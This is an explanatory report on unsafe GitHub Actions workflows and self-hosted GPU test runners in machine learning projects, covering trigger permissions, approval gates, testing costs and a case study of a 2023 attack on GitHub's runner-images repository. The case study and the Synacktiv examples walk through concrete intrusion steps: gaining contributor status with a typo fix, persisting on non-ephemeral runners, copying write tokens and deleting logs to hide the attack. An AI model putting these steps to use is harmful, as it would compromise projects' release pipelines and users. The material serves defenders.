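# Self-hosted test machines and unsafe pull-request workflows in machine learning projects

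## How a stranger's pull request comes to run on a project's machines

Open-source software projects accept code from strangers, and most large projects test that code automatically before anyone has read it closely. GitHub, the site that hosts most of these projects, has a built-in testing service called GitHub Actions. It can run the tests on virtual machines that GitHub supplies or on machines that the project connects itself. Many machine learning projects connect their own because their code needs graphics processors (GPUs) or other special hardware. Security researchers showed that an outsider's proposed change to PyTorch or TensorFlow, two of the most widely used libraries for building neural networks, could reach such a machine and, through it, the credentials used to publish the software. Some projects, with or without special hardware, have a related weakness because they give their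 credentials to automated jobs that any outsider can start.

### From fork to test result

A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. Only people with write access can alter it directly. Suppose a graduate student without that access finds that a numerical library returns the wrong answer for empty arrays. She makes a fork, her own copy of the repository on GitHub, and corrects the function there. She then opens a pull request, a proposal that the project merge her change. Anyone with a GitHub account can do this.

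The maintainers want to know whether the student's correction breaks anything else. Continuous integration means building and testing each proposed change automatically, to catch faults while the change is still small. In GitHub Actions, a project sets this up with workflows, which are text files in the repository that list commands to run and name the event that triggers them, such as the opening of a pull request. According to GitHub's reference page *Events that trigger workflows*, GitHub sends the pull request event to the original repository and not to the fork, so the tests of her correction run as part of the project she wants to change. They normally run against a merge commit, a trial version of the project with her correction included. If she adds another commit, the tests run again.

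Each workflow contains one or more jobs, and each job is a series of steps. A step is either a command or a prepackaged routine, such as the "checkout" action that copies the code onto the machine. The machine that runs a job is called the runner. For the student's change, one job might check the formatting while another fetches the code, installs Python and the library's dependencies, and runs the test suite. A maintainer may have to approve the run first, since GitHub requires approval for some outsiders' pull requests. Then GitHub finds a free runner, the runner carries out the steps, and a green tick or a red cross appears beside the pull request.

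Nobody made a mistake in this sequence, yet a machine executed a stranger's program, because testing a change requires running it. The student could also have edited the tests, the build script, or a configuration file that lists more software to install, and the runner would have executed whatever she put there. The project's safety therefore depends on what her code can reach while it runs.

### What GitHub hands to the job

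A secret is a password or key that the project stores with GitHub for use in chosen jobs. The GITHUB_TOKEN is a temporary credential that GitHub issues to each job. The job can use it to read or change the repository, depending on the token's permissions.

How much of this the student's job receives depends on the trigger. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that with the ordinary trigger, pull_request, GitHub takes the workflow file from the merge commit, so the student controls the list of commands as well as the code under test. This lets a contributor who improves the test procedure see the new version run before anyone merges it. To limit the risk, GitHub withholds the project's secrets and issues a read-only token. In a public repository, such a token gives her very little that she could not already download.

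A workflow with a read-only token cannot do some routine chores, such as labelling the student's pull request or posting a comment about how much of her code the tests cover. GitHub offers two other triggers for such work. A workflow on pull_request_target starts when the pull request arrives, as an ordinary test would, but uses the project's own version of the workflow file. A workflow on workflow_run starts when another workflow begins or finishes. GitHub (2020) introduced workflow_run with the example of a second workflow that analyses the output of the pull request's tests and posts the result as a comment.

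| Trigger | Whose workflow file GitHub uses | Secrets | What the GITHUB_TOKEN may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| pull_request | The version in the pull request's merge commit, which the fork's author can edit | None | Read only |
| pull_request_target | The version on the project's default branch | Available | Read and write, unless the project restricts it |
| workflow_run | The version on the project's default branch | Available, even if the first workflow had none | Read and write, unless the project restricts it, even if the first workflow could only read |

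Giving a pull_request_target workflow credentials is reasonable as long as it runs only what is on the default branch, the project's main line of code, which outsiders cannot edit. It becomes dangerous when a maintainer sets the checkout step to fetch a contributor's version instead, perhaps because testing that code requires secrets to download packages from a private server. Fetching the code doesn't run it, but the next step, which builds or tests it, runs it with access to the project's credentials. This attack is called a pwn request. In *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, written for the Python Software Foundation, Fiedler and Larson (2026) remark that the unsafe version of such a file is one line away from the safe one. They don't regard the maintainers who made this mistake as careless.

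A workflow_run workflow has the same weakness if it executes files left by the earlier, unprivileged tests, because an outsider may have written them. A workflow on the issue_comment trigger also has access to secrets, and it starts when anybody comments on an issue or a pull request. GitHub has tightened several of these defaults over the years, and it set December 2 as the date for blocking pull_request_target in public repositories that have not explicitly allowed it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026).

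### How a job finds its machine

All of the limits on pull_request concern credentials that GitHub issues, so they don't protect the runner. This hardly matters for a GitHub-hosted runner, because GitHub creates a fresh virtual machine for the job and destroys it afterwards. A hostile job could still waste some computing time, which the approval gate exists largely to prevent.

To set up a self-hosted runner, the owner of a machine installs GitHub's runner program on it and registers it. The program then stays in contact with GitHub and picks up jobs. The owner can attach the machine to a single repository, to an organisation (an account that holds many repositories) or to an enterprise that spans several organisations. In its guidance on secure use, GitHub recommends the organisation or enterprise level to teams that manage their machines centrally, because repositories cannot share a runner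 that belongs to only one of them. Teams with expensive hardware have a strong reason to share it, but jobs from many repositories can then run on the same machine, and one hostile job may affect them all. An organisation can reduce this risk by putting its runners into groups and choosing which repositories may use each group.

GitHub matches jobs to self-hosted runners by label. A new runner automatically gets the label "self-hosted", plus one for its operating system and one for its processor type. The owner can add others, such as "gpu", which GitHub's *Using self-hosted runners in a workflow* uses as an example for machines with graphics hardware. Each job in a workflow file lists the labels it needs, and a runner must have all of them to qualify. A job that lists "self-hosted", "linux", "x64" and "gpu" will not run on a Linux server that lacks the "gpu" label. GitHub sends the job to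 a qualifying runner that is online and idle.

Under pull_request, the workflow file comes from the student's merge commit, so she can change the line with the labels. Suppose the library's maintainers test outsiders' code on GitHub-hosted runners and keep one GPU server of their own for nightly speed measurements. The nightly workflow is public, so anyone can read its labels. If the student's version of the test workflow lists those labels, her job qualifies for the GPU server, although the maintainers never meant pull requests to run there.

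This follows from two documented rules together, and is easy to miss when reading either alone. Even if a maintainer finds that every pull request test on the default branch names a GitHub-hosted runner, the GPU server may still be reachable, depending on the approval gate and the settings for who may use the runner. BoostSecurity, which sells tools for securing software pipelines, also ties the risk to the organisation's runner settings in the documentation for its workflow scanner. It adds that an outsider needs no software flaw to run code on such a machine, and that most runners let a job take administrator rights. A security vendor has an interest in making the danger sound large, but GitHub's own documentation supports the main point that the read-only token limits what the student can do to the repository through GitHub but does not limit what she does to the server.

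### How close the tests are to the releases

Many projects use GitHub Actions to publish their software as well as test it, which gives an attacker more to gain. Releasing a Python library usually means uploading it to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public collection from which users install packages. A workflow can build and upload the package when a maintainer marks a commit with a tag, a fixed name such as "v1.4", or creates a release on GitHub's website. The workflow needs a credential for the upload, often a PyPI key that the project has stored as a secret.

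Tests and releases thus share a repository, a set of stored secrets and sometimes the same runners. Code that runs in a test can reach the release process by several short routes.

The most direct route is through the machine itself. Many self-hosted runners are non-ephemeral, meaning they keep their state and take one job after another. A program that the student's job leaves running may still be there when a job from the default branch arrives with a more powerful token and some secrets, which the program can copy. The server may also hold credentials unrelated to GitHub. GitHub's guidance tells owners to consider what keys are stored on the machine and whether it can reach the metadata services of a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. A program can often obtain the machine's own cloud credentials from these services.

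Anyone holding a token with write permission can alter the code that goes into the next release, and GitHub warns that any user with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured there. Personal access tokens are more dangerous because they last longer and act as a particular GitHub user. GitHub notes that the older "classic" kind gives access to every repository that the user can access, including those of the organisations the user belongs to. If a project uses a maintainer's classic token for a small task in one repository, the theft of that token can expose dozens of others.

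An attacker may not need to see the publishing credential to publish a malicious release. Fiedler and Larson describe an attack in April 2026 on elementary-data, a Python package for monitoring data. One of the project's workflows ran whenever somebody posted a comment, and it inserted the comment's text into a shell command, a flaw known as script injection. With a single crafted comment on a pull request, the attacker ran commands with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used that token to add a malicious file and tag a new release, which the project's usual publishing workflow then built and uploaded to PyPI. The attack did not involve a self-hosted runner, but someone who had taken such a token from a test machine could publish a release in the same way.

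An attacker with a job's GITHUB_TOKEN ordinarily can't trigger a release by pushing a tag, because GitHub doesn't start new workflows for most events caused with that token. The rule has exceptions, including the event that starts a workflow on request, and it doesn't cover personal access tokens. A project can also require a named reviewer to approve any job that uses its publishing credential. This protects the credential until the reviewer approves a genuine release, but if the approved job runs on a compromised self-hosted machine, the attacker can then take the credential.

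### GitHub's advice

GitHub says that self-hosted runners "should almost never be used for public repositories". As the student's pull request illustrates, any user can open a pull request against a public repository, and the code in it can compromise the machine. A GitHub-hosted runner starts each job clean and is deleted afterwards, so an intruder can't remain on it. GitHub can't guarantee this for a machine that someone else operates, where untrusted code may leave changes that persist after the job ends.

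A weaker form of the warning applies to private repositories, where an attacker must be able to fork the repository and open a pull request. Generally, anyone who can read the repository can do this. At a large company, that may be thousands of employees and contractors.

GitHub also warns that wiping the runner after every job may work less well than owners hope, because they cannot be sure that the runner has taken only one job before the wipe. Just-in-time runners solve that problem, since GitHub registers each one for at most one job and then removes it. But removing the registration does not clean the computer, so information can still leak between jobs if the owner starts the next runner on the same uncleaned hardware.

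The word "almost" allows exceptions, and GitHub assumes elsewhere in its documentation that some projects will make them. On its page about pull_request_target, it tells projects that combine the trigger with self-hosted runners to isolate the machines from internal resources and never to reuse a runner environment between runs.

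## Why machine learning projects test on their own hardware

Large machine learning projects connect their own machines to public repositories even though GitHub advises against it. The main reason is that GitHub doesn't rent out most of the hardware their software has to work on. Another is that chip makers and cloud companies will often lend a project machines it couldn't afford to rent.

### What an ordinary virtual machine cannot test

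A neural network spends most of its computing time on a few operations, such as multiplying large matrices. A library runs these on the GPU as kernels, small programs written for the GPU's many processors. A machine without a GPU can compile a kernel but can't run it. The developers of XLA, which compiles programs written with Google's JAX library for particular chips, therefore test compiling and running separately. According to OpenXLA's *AMD ROCm Continuous Integration*, one job compiles XLA for AMD's GPUs on a plain Linux machine to catch code that no longer builds. Another runs the tests on a machine with an AMD Instinct GPU, since code that compiles may still crash or return wrong numbers.

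Passing a test on one GPU is also weak evidence that code will work on another. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) describes how developers test vLLM, a widely used program for running large language models. A change that works on NVIDIA's H100 may fail to compile for AMD, run more slowly on NVIDIA's newer B200, or slightly alter a model's output on one type of hardware. The project sorts its test machines into 58 queues by hardware.

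The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so software splits them across several. These GPUs exchange partial results throughout the computation, and a machine with a single GPU can't test that exchange. OpenXLA leaves such tests out of its AMD job and reserves them for a separate host with several GPUs. In May 2026, vLLM's developers released version 0.20.0 with a fault that broke gpt-oss, an openly available model from OpenAI, when users split it across more than one NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. The release also made another model, DeepSeek V4, much slower on NVIDIA's GB200. The automatic tests caught neither fault, and the maintainers had to issue two emergency patches within days.

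With a performance fault like the DeepSeek one, the server usually still starts and answers every request, but more slowly. To catch such faults, developers have to time the software on the hardware its users have. vLLM's maintainers now run these timing tests every night for 17 combinations of model and hardware.

Testing on Arm processors, which use a different instruction set from the Intel and AMD chips in most servers, was once a stronger reason to self-host than it is now. In an older JAX discussion thread, *CI for linux-aarch64*, a maintainer said the project's public Arm tests covered less than those on an internal system and promised more Arm runners within weeks. GitHub's standard runners, which are free for public repositories, now include Arm machines, so a project that needs only a small Arm build no longer has to own one.

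### The GPU that GitHub rents out

GitHub made GPU runners generally available in July 2024, and two years later it still offered only one size. The August 2026 version of GitHub's *Machine sizes for larger runners* lists a virtual machine with 4 processor cores, 28 GB of RAM and one Tesla T4, a card with 16 GB of memory that NVIDIA launched in 2018. The only other GPU on the list is built into one of the Apple machines, so a project can't rent an AMD card from GitHub, or two NVIDIA cards in one machine.

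A language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 14 of the 16 GB on the T4 in GitHub's machine before it processes any text. For its smaller tests, vLLM divides each NVIDIA H200 into seven slices of 18 GB, so each slice has more memory than the whole T4. The T4 is still adequate for checking that a small library runs on an NVIDIA GPU.

Public repositories have to pay to use GitHub's GPU machines. GitHub (2025) reports that public projects used 11.5 billion free minutes on its standard runners in 2025, worth about $184 million. But the GPU machines belong to a separate class called larger runners, which GitHub states in its price list "are not free for public repositories". Only organisations and enterprises on a paid plan can use larger runners, and they can't use their plan's free minutes on them. In a guide to moving tests onto its own cloud service, Hugging Face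 (2026), which hosts many openly available models, called GPU access "not something most open-source projects can just turn on".

### What a month of GPU tests costs

Suppose a library's GPU test suite takes 30 minutes on one GPU, and the maintainers run it once for each of 20 pull requests a day. They would use 10 GPU-hours a day, or 300 in a 30-day month.

The month costs $936 on GitHub's Linux GPU machine, at $0.052 a minute. Hugging Face ran a 45-second test of its Trackio library on a cloud T4 for less than a cent, which puts the rate below 80 cents an hour. The cloud company Spheron advertised the H100, a much faster card, at $2.96 an hour on December 5, 2026.

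| Machine | Price per hour | 300 hours of tests |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's runner with one T4 | $3.12 | $936 |
| Cloud machine with one T4 | Under $0.80 | Under $240 |
| Cloud machine with one H100 | $2.96 | $888 |
| Donated machine | Nothing to the project | Nothing to the project |

An hour on GitHub's T4 costs slightly more than an hour on a rented H100, which would probably finish the suite sooner. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of renting, because it leaves out storage, the time a machine takes to start, and the work of connecting it to GitHub Actions. It also assumes that somebody switches the machine off between tests. Leaving an H100 on all month costs about $2,131, more than twice as much. All the figures rise if contributors revise their pull requests and the tests run again.

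Any cloud machine that a project connects in this way is a self-hosted runner, even though the project doesn't own it. Hugging Face's system starts a machine when GitHub queues a job, registers it as a runner with a short-lived token, and shuts it down after that one job. vLLM treats the machines it rents by the hour similarly. Luu says this is done to save money and calls the clean machine for every test a bonus. With hourly billing, shutting machines down after each job is therefore both cheaper and safer. If a donated server is running anyway, wiping it between jobs saves its owner no money and uses up some testing time.

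The largest projects can't afford to rent their test machines. vLLM's tests used 13 million minutes of machine time in June 2026, which would have cost $676,000 at the price of GitHub's GPU machine. This estimate is rough because some of the jobs need no GPU and many need a far better one than the T4 in GitHub's machine. Luu values the donated machines at millions of dollars a year.

In December 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that it would charge $0.002 a minute for the use of customers' own machines, called self-hosted runners, from March 1, 2026. Customers objected, and GitHub postponed the fee to reconsider it. As of August 2026, the fee was still postponed, with no new date. In the example above, a private repository would have paid $36 a month, but the plan exempted public repositories from the start. An open-source project therefore pays GitHub by the minute for the T4 and nothing for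 connecting its own machine, although GitHub advises against connecting one for security reasons.

### How long the tests take

Two recent studies help explain why the price of a minute matters so much to these projects. *Characterizing and Predicting the Longest CI Builds in Machine Learning Projects* (Huang, da Costa and colleagues, 2026) covers 269,930 builds (runs of a testing workflow) from 107 open-source projects that use GitHub Actions. The longest 18% of builds took at least 39.2 minutes each and accounted for 80.3% of the total build time, and 39% of these long builds failed.

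Projects that provide frameworks or other infrastructure produced 98.4% of the long builds, partly because they produced 81.1% of all builds. Their builds were also more likely to be long, at 21.8% against at most 10.5% in any other category. Huang and colleagues also sorted the workflows by purpose. Among builds from workflows that need a GPU or CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, 36.0% were long, compared with 11.9% for general testing workflows. However, only 11 of the 289 workflows needed a GPU or CUDA, and workflows that test a project against a particular framework had an even higher share of long builds, at 47.9%.

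The other study, *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 155 practitioners from 47 projects. Of these, 75% expected machine learning projects to have longer builds than other software. They attributed this to project complexity, model training, the demand for computing resources, large amounts of data, and many software dependencies. An earlier study by the same group compared 93 machine learning projects with 92 others and found that builds in the machine learning projects often took longer.

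Neither study shows that long builds lead projects to run their own machines, or that self-hosting makes builds faster. Huang and colleagues had no data on the hardware or on whether a runner was free. They measured each build from start to finish, so an hour spent waiting for a scarce GPU could look the same as an hour of testing. They also left out tests run on services other than GitHub Actions, such as vLLM's GPU tests. Bernardo and colleagues recorded what developers believed about build times. The evidence that projects self-host because they need to comes from GitHub's short list of GPU machines and from the projects' own accounts.

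### Who supplies the machines

PyTorch depends on corporate backers for its testing. The PyTorch Foundation (2026), which hosts PyTorch, vLLM and two other projects, wrote that its testing "would not be sustainable" without the hardware, engineering work and expertise that members and partners contribute. It named Meta, Amazon's cloud division AWS, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA as contributors. Companies can also give cloud credits or money for testing through the foundation's *PyTorch Cloud Credit Program*, as AWS has done. Some contributors set up machines themselves. Red Hat's *[PyTorch][Upstream CI] Implement Test Infrastructure with Self-Hosted Runner* describes how the company's engineers prepared a runner with an H200 GPU for the full PyTorch suite of about 20,400 tests, which they split into five parts.

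vLLM draws on a wider circle. vLLM's *Sponsors* names 20 donors of computing resources, among them three chip makers, many cloud companies, the game company Roblox and two campuses of the University of California. A chip maker has an obvious interest in such gifts, because customers are less likely to buy a GPU on which popular software doesn't work.

Foundations and individuals supply machines too. WarpX, a physics simulation program, can test pull requests on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs at the University of Oregon. According to WarpX's *How to test a pull request on GPUs*, a working group of the High Performance Software Foundation provides the GPUs. More informally, people who want to contribute a machine to ggml-org, the organisation behind the language model program llama.cpp, can ask for a runner token in a comment or an email. A project that accepts such an offer has to trust the owner,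 who controls the machine that runs the tests.

Luu reports that some donors give vLLM's team full access to their machines, while others manage the hardware themselves or impose strict security rules. To accommodate all of them, vLLM uses Buildkite, a commercial testing service. The team creates a queue and gives the donor a token. The donor then starts Buildkite's agent, a program that connects outward to the service to fetch test jobs. The donor doesn't have to open its network to incoming connections or give anyone an account on the machine.

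This arrangement makes donating easy, but a firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't keep out a hostile test, because the agent fetches the test and runs it inside the donor's network. The maintainers who decide which code to test may also be unable to inspect or clean the machine afterwards.

### When an outsider's code reaches a GPU

Projects with similar hardware test on it at different times. XLA's maintainers test changes before merging them. Its AMD workflow uses the ordinary pull_request trigger and runs on a self-hosted machine in AMD's fleet, with a token that can only read the repository. The workflow tests XLA itself and, for changes to the main branch, also builds JAX with the altered compiler and tests it. Contributors quickly learn if a change breaks JAX on AMD hardware, but outsiders' unmerged code also runs on AMD's machine. NVIDIA supplements JAX's public tests with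 nightly runs on its own machines, from the H100 and A100 to the newer B300 and GB300.

vLLM puts a person's decision in between. Every pull request gets light checks, such as formatting, on GitHub Actions. The heavier tests start on Buildkite once a committer, a developer with the right to merge changes, thinks the pull request is ready. Buildkite then selects jobs according to the files that changed. A correction to the documentation may need only a handful, while a change to important kernels can start more than 100 at once. In June 2026 as many as 1,400 runners were working at the same time.

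The machines behind vLLM's queues differ in how much they carry over from one job to the next. The rented ones shut down after a single job, and on the clusters each job gets its own container, an isolated environment on a shared machine. A server with eight A100 GPUs and an Arm server run the agent continuously and take one job after another. All the machines that build vLLM can read from its shared store of compiled code, but only those working on the main branch can write to it, so the build of an unmerged pull request can't leave an altered file there for a later release.

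Hugging Face follows a similar policy for Transformers, its library of ready-made models. According to Hugging Face's *Pull request checks*, the routine tests on a pull request skip any test marked as slow, including those that download real models or need a lot of computing power. A maintainer starts the slow tests on a machine with an NVIDIA A10 GPU once the pull request is under review.

Some projects also use self-hosted runners for tests that don't need special hardware. IREE's *GitHub Actions* describes the usual mix for a machine learning compiler, with some jobs on GitHub's machines and others on self-hosted ones to cover more platforms and accelerators. The developers of Keras, a library for building neural networks, went further in April 2026 and moved all their CPU tests to self-hosted runners too, according to the project's commit log. Once developers have such machines, they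 may find it simpler to run everything there, including tests that GitHub would run for free.

*GitHub Actions*, a guide from RAPIDS, NVIDIA's family of GPU data science libraries, advises projects to run GPU tests "intentionally rather than on every pull request from every contributor", mainly to control costs. It recommends setting a spending limit and running GPU tests every night, or only when someone changes files that contain GPU code. It also describes a method used by scikit-learn, a popular library for conventional machine learning. A maintainer starts the GPU workflow by adding the label "GPU CI" to a pull request, and a second workflow removes the label so that someone must decide again before the next run.

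The label works well against waste but is weak protection against an attacker. In RAPIDS's example, a pull_request workflow checks for the label, so an outsider can edit that check in the pull request. On a GPU machine rented from GitHub, the likely damage is a larger bill, up to the spending limit. A project that uses the same method with a self-hosted machine needs a safeguard that the outsider can't edit, such as the approval gate or the organisation's settings for who may use the runner.

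## GitHub's runner-images repository: one typo fix and a machine that remembers

In July 2023, GitHub was running self-hosted machines on its public repository runner-images, and little more than the approval gate kept outsiders' code off them. The repository contains the source code for the disk images of GitHub-hosted runners. Each job runs on a fresh copy of one of these images, so anything hidden in the image would be on the job's machine from the start. Adnan Khan, a security researcher then at Praetorian, reached the machines that built the images after fixing a typo.

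### A one-character correction

Khan, in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, dates the weakness from February to July 25, 2023. During that time the repository used non-ephemeral runners and GitHub's default approval setting, which required a maintainer's consent only for first-time contributors.

According to slides that Khan and his colleague John Stawinski later showed at the Black Hat security conference, Khan opened a new GitHub account on July 17 and proposed a one-character typo fix on July 18, which the maintainers merged on July 20. GitHub then began to show the word "Contributor" beside his name. Khan insists that the people who accepted the fix did nothing wrong, and it is hard to see what they should have noticed.

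On Friday, July 21, Khan opened a second pull request that changed the workflow for checking the formatting of the repository's files. The official version ran on a GitHub-hosted runner, but his version listed the labels of the machines that built the images and replaced the formatting check with his own script. GitHub used Khan's version because the trigger was pull_request. The jobs started without anyone's approval because he was now a contributor.

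The script installed another copy of GitHub's runner program and registered it with a private repository that Khan controlled. Khan didn't know what firewalls protected the machines, but the machines needed access to GitHub for their ordinary work. Six new runners soon appeared in his repository, and he could send them commands. He then closed the pull request.

Khan reported the weakness to GitHub on July 22. GitHub confirmed it on July 25 and made the first repairs that day, and Khan removed his remaining access on July 26, five days after the attack. Khan's *welcome to my blog there is more to come* (2023) records that GitHub closed the report in November, rated its severity Critical and paid $20,000.

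### What the approval gate was for

GitHub added the gate in April 2021 to stop people from stealing computing time. Cryptocurrency prices had risen, and more people were opening pull requests just to run mining programs on GitHub's machines. GitHub's abuse checks could also block the account of the project that received the pull request. GitHub (2021) announced that it would penalize the owner of the fork instead, and that a first-time contributor's workflows would wait until somebody with write access approved them.

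GitHub stopped only first-time contributors because it wanted to keep most testing automatic. It had talked to several maintainers and called the rule "a good balance". The rule is reasonable against mining because a miner needs many accounts and repositories, and getting a useful change merged for each one would take more work than the computing time is worth. But someone who wants to reach one valuable machine needs to get only one change merged.

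At first nobody could turn off or adjust the gate. Within a week, developers of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, were discussing the extra work in a mailing-list thread called *GitHub actions restrictions*. One found it tiring for a large project to click through every pull request. The thread also mentions a proposal to require approval only when a pull request changed sensitive files, such as workflows and shell scripts. The same developer doubted that this would block all malicious code, and was right, because a test run also executes ordinary source files. GitHub added more settings in July 2021 in response to feedback.

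In 2026 a public repository has three settings to choose from. The table shows how each one applies to people who don't belong to the project or its organisation.

| Setting | New GitHub account, nothing merged | Older account, nothing merged | Any account with a merged change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time contributors who are new to GitHub | Needs approval | Runs automatically | Runs automatically |
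| First-time contributors (the default) | Needs approval | Needs approval | Runs automatically |
| All external contributors | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval |

"Merged" here means merged into the repository in question. GitHub checks both the author of the pull request and the person whose action triggered the run, so a newcomer can't avoid the gate by acting on a contributor's pull request. Owners can choose the setting for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise. Since July 2025, administrators have also been able to read and change it through an API, so an organisation with hundreds of repositories can check them all with a script.

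The default setting is still the one that Khan got past, but GitHub now describes the risk differently. In its August 2021 documentation, GitHub wrote that altered workflows could be "an annoyance for maintainers" and did not mention self-hosted runners in its instructions for the gate. The current version keeps that phrase but adds two warnings. One describes the typo method and notes that the harmless change can even enter the repository as part of another person's pull request. In the other, GitHub says the gate is meant to limit the use of computing resources on GitHub-hosted runners, and tells owners of self-hosted runners to follow its security advice whatever setting they choose.

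### Requiring approval every time

Khan recommends the strictest setting for every public repository with self-hosted runners, which he calls "a no-brainer". It would have stopped his attack as he carried it out, because his second pull request would have needed a maintainer's approval even though he was already a contributor. The maintainer would have seen that it replaced a formatting check with an unfamiliar script and sent the job to the image-building machines. Khan writes that to get past a reviewer, an attacker would have to hide the malicious part in a much larger and otherwise legitimate change.

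How well this works depends on what the reviewer looks at. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to inspect the changed files before they approve a run and to be especially alert to changes in the workflow folder. Following that advice would have caught Khan's edit. It helps less when the attacker instead puts hostile code in a test or build script that the approved workflow runs. Judging whether code is safe to run, before knowing whether it works, may take hours for a large change to a numerical library.

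The reviewed code may also differ from the code that runs. An approval covers only the current commit, so any later commit needs a new approval. However, some workflows set the checkout step to fetch the latest state of the pull request. If the contributor changes the pull request after the approval but before the checkout, the machine runs code that nobody has reviewed. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, warns its developers about this on its wiki. Maintainers can prevent it by fetching the exact commit that started the run, which the checkout step does by default.

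According to the same guidance, the gate has no effect on workflows that start on pull_request_target or issue_comment, and it doesn't help if an attacker has taken over an account with write access. GitHub exempts pull_request_target because the workflow comes from the project's own branch, but that doesn't protect against a pwn request. GitHub scheduled a separate default block on that trigger for December 2026, but a project that explicitly allows the trigger still gets no help from the gate.

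The Apache Software Foundation's *GitHub Actions Policy* requires approval for all external contributors by default. A project that wants to require it only for first-time contributors must hold a vote and promise to watch its workflows for abuse. Developers of Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing tasks, asked for such an exemption in the foundation's issue tracker. Their tests ran a few hundred checks automatically, and outside contributors corrected their code until every check passed, sometimes over five to ten rounds. Committers sometimes took a day or two to look at a pull request even after its tests had passed. If each round had to wait that long for approval, the delays would add up to 5 to 20 days.

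The Airflow developers expected many contributors to give up, and the rest to pester committers for approvals. They also argued that the rule would only create "a false sense of security", because a committer who has approved several small corrections to the same change will stop reading them. They made these predictions in a request for an exemption and offered no measurements, but they had already found the approvals for first-time contributors annoying. The objection about attention is serious, because an attacker could send a harmless first version and add the hostile code in the eighth round.

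Other projects have had similar trouble. Kevin Liu, who works on Apache Iceberg, a format for large data tables, announced that five Iceberg repositories had moved to the loosest approval setting because approvals were slowing down reviews. In *Workflows never approved for a week*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, Partha-Shankar asked for help with a small correction whose tests had not started about a week after a maintainer had sorted and labelled it. GitHub deletes runs that have waited more than 30 days for approval.

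Liu expected the looser setting to add "minimal risk". That is plausible for tests on GitHub-hosted runners, where a hostile job can do little harm. With a non-ephemeral self-hosted runner, it would be less safe than the setting Khan faced, because an attacker with an older account wouldn't need to correct a typo first. Machine learning projects often use both kinds of runner, but the approval setting applies to the whole repository, so a strict setting meant to protect one GPU server also delays the formatting check on a GitHub-hosted machine.

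Restricting the runner avoids that problem. Since March 2022, GitHub has let organisations reserve a group of runners for chosen workflows at a chosen version. An outsider can still write the group's labels into a pull request, but the edited workflow isn't the approved version, so GitHub won't send its job to those machines. Khan calls this feature hard to configure. It also doesn't suit a project that wants to test outsiders' code on its GPU server, because an approved workflow that builds a contributor's change still runs that person's code on the machine.

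GitHub (2026) announced in July that it would hold any workflow run it considers potentially malicious in a public repository until someone with write access approves it. It added this check because attackers were using stolen credentials to push malicious workflows. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) points out that GitHub hasn't disclosed what makes a run suspicious or how often it expects false alarms. Maintainers therefore can't tell whether the check would hold a pull request like Khan's, and a reviewer would still have to decide whether to approve the run.

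### How a program outlives its job

The jobs that Khan got past the gate had read-only tokens and none of the project's secrets. He got the valuable credentials by staying on the machines until other jobs arrived.

The runner program includes a listener that waits for jobs. When a job arrives, the listener starts a second process, the worker, which runs the job's steps as further processes. The worker ends with the job, while the listener waits for the next one. On a non-ephemeral runner, the computer doesn't restart between jobs, and nobody restores its disk. A program that a step started in the background can therefore keep running, and any file the job changed stays changed. An attacker could replace a tool that later jobs use, such as a compiler, and those jobs would run the altered version.

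Self-hosted runners are non-ephemeral by default. Khan notes that anyone who follows the steps on GitHub's page for adding one gets this kind, and that the page gave no prominent warning about public repositories.

On a machine that has worked on the repository before, the checkout step clears leftover files from the old copy of the code before it fetches the new version, but only in the project's working folder. Khan found this out by accident when a mistake in his script put his runner program inside that folder on the Linux machine and the next scheduled build deleted it. On the macOS machine, the program was elsewhere on the disk and survived.

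An intruder has to be present while the later job runs. *Granite* (2025), a paper on limiting the permissions of workflow tokens, explains that GitHub cancels each GITHUB_TOKEN when its job ends, so a token from an earlier job is useless. During the job, though, the token may be stored in an ordinary file. GitHub's image builds used a version of the checkout step that, by default, saved the token in a settings file next to the code so that later steps could fetch or push changes. If a workflow inserts a password into a command, the runner also writes the completed command to a temporary script, which stays on the disk until the job ends. A program left behind by an earlier job can read both files if it runs under the same user account.

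The risk grows with the number of jobs that run while an intruder is on the machine. Suppose that 2% of jobs carry a token with write access, and that these jobs arrive at random. The chance that none of the next 50 jobs has such a token is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so an intruder who stays for 50 jobs has about a 64% chance of encountering at least one. If the machine runs 25 jobs a day, that takes two days, and over five days the chance rises to 92%. An ephemeral runner takes no later jobs, so the chance is zero, although the hostile job can still attack whatever it can reach while it runs.

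The image builds ran on a nightly schedule, and their public logs showed that their tokens had write access. Such tokens were common at the time. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, recalls that GitHub made tokens read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. Khan timed the second pull request to run shortly before a build. When the build started, his program on the macOS machine copied the token from the settings file.

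He used it to delete the logs of the jobs his pull request started, which removed the most obvious public evidence of the attack. By his account, GitHub hadn't detected the intrusion. A clean list of past runs therefore doesn't prove that a project escaped a similar attack, because an intruder with a write token may be able to edit that list.

Smaller projects had the same weakness. *GitHub Actions exploitation* (Vincent, 2024) describes tests by the French security company Synacktiv on two of them. At Scroll, a blockchain company, a pull request could reach a machine where any job could gain administrator rights without a password. People with write access also started speed measurements by hand on that machine, so an intruder could have waited to capture one of their tokens. On a second Scroll machine, the list of running programs showed that GitHub's runner had been running since the previous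 year.

The other project was the Haskell language server, which helps programmers write Haskell code. Vincent's job there ran inside a container, which normally separates a program from the rest of the machine. But the container's settings are part of the workflow file, which whoever opens a pull request can edit. Vincent requested access to the server's entire disk and got it, including the administrator's files and users' home folders. The project used the same server to build the Linux packages for its releases.

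### What Khan reached and what he inferred

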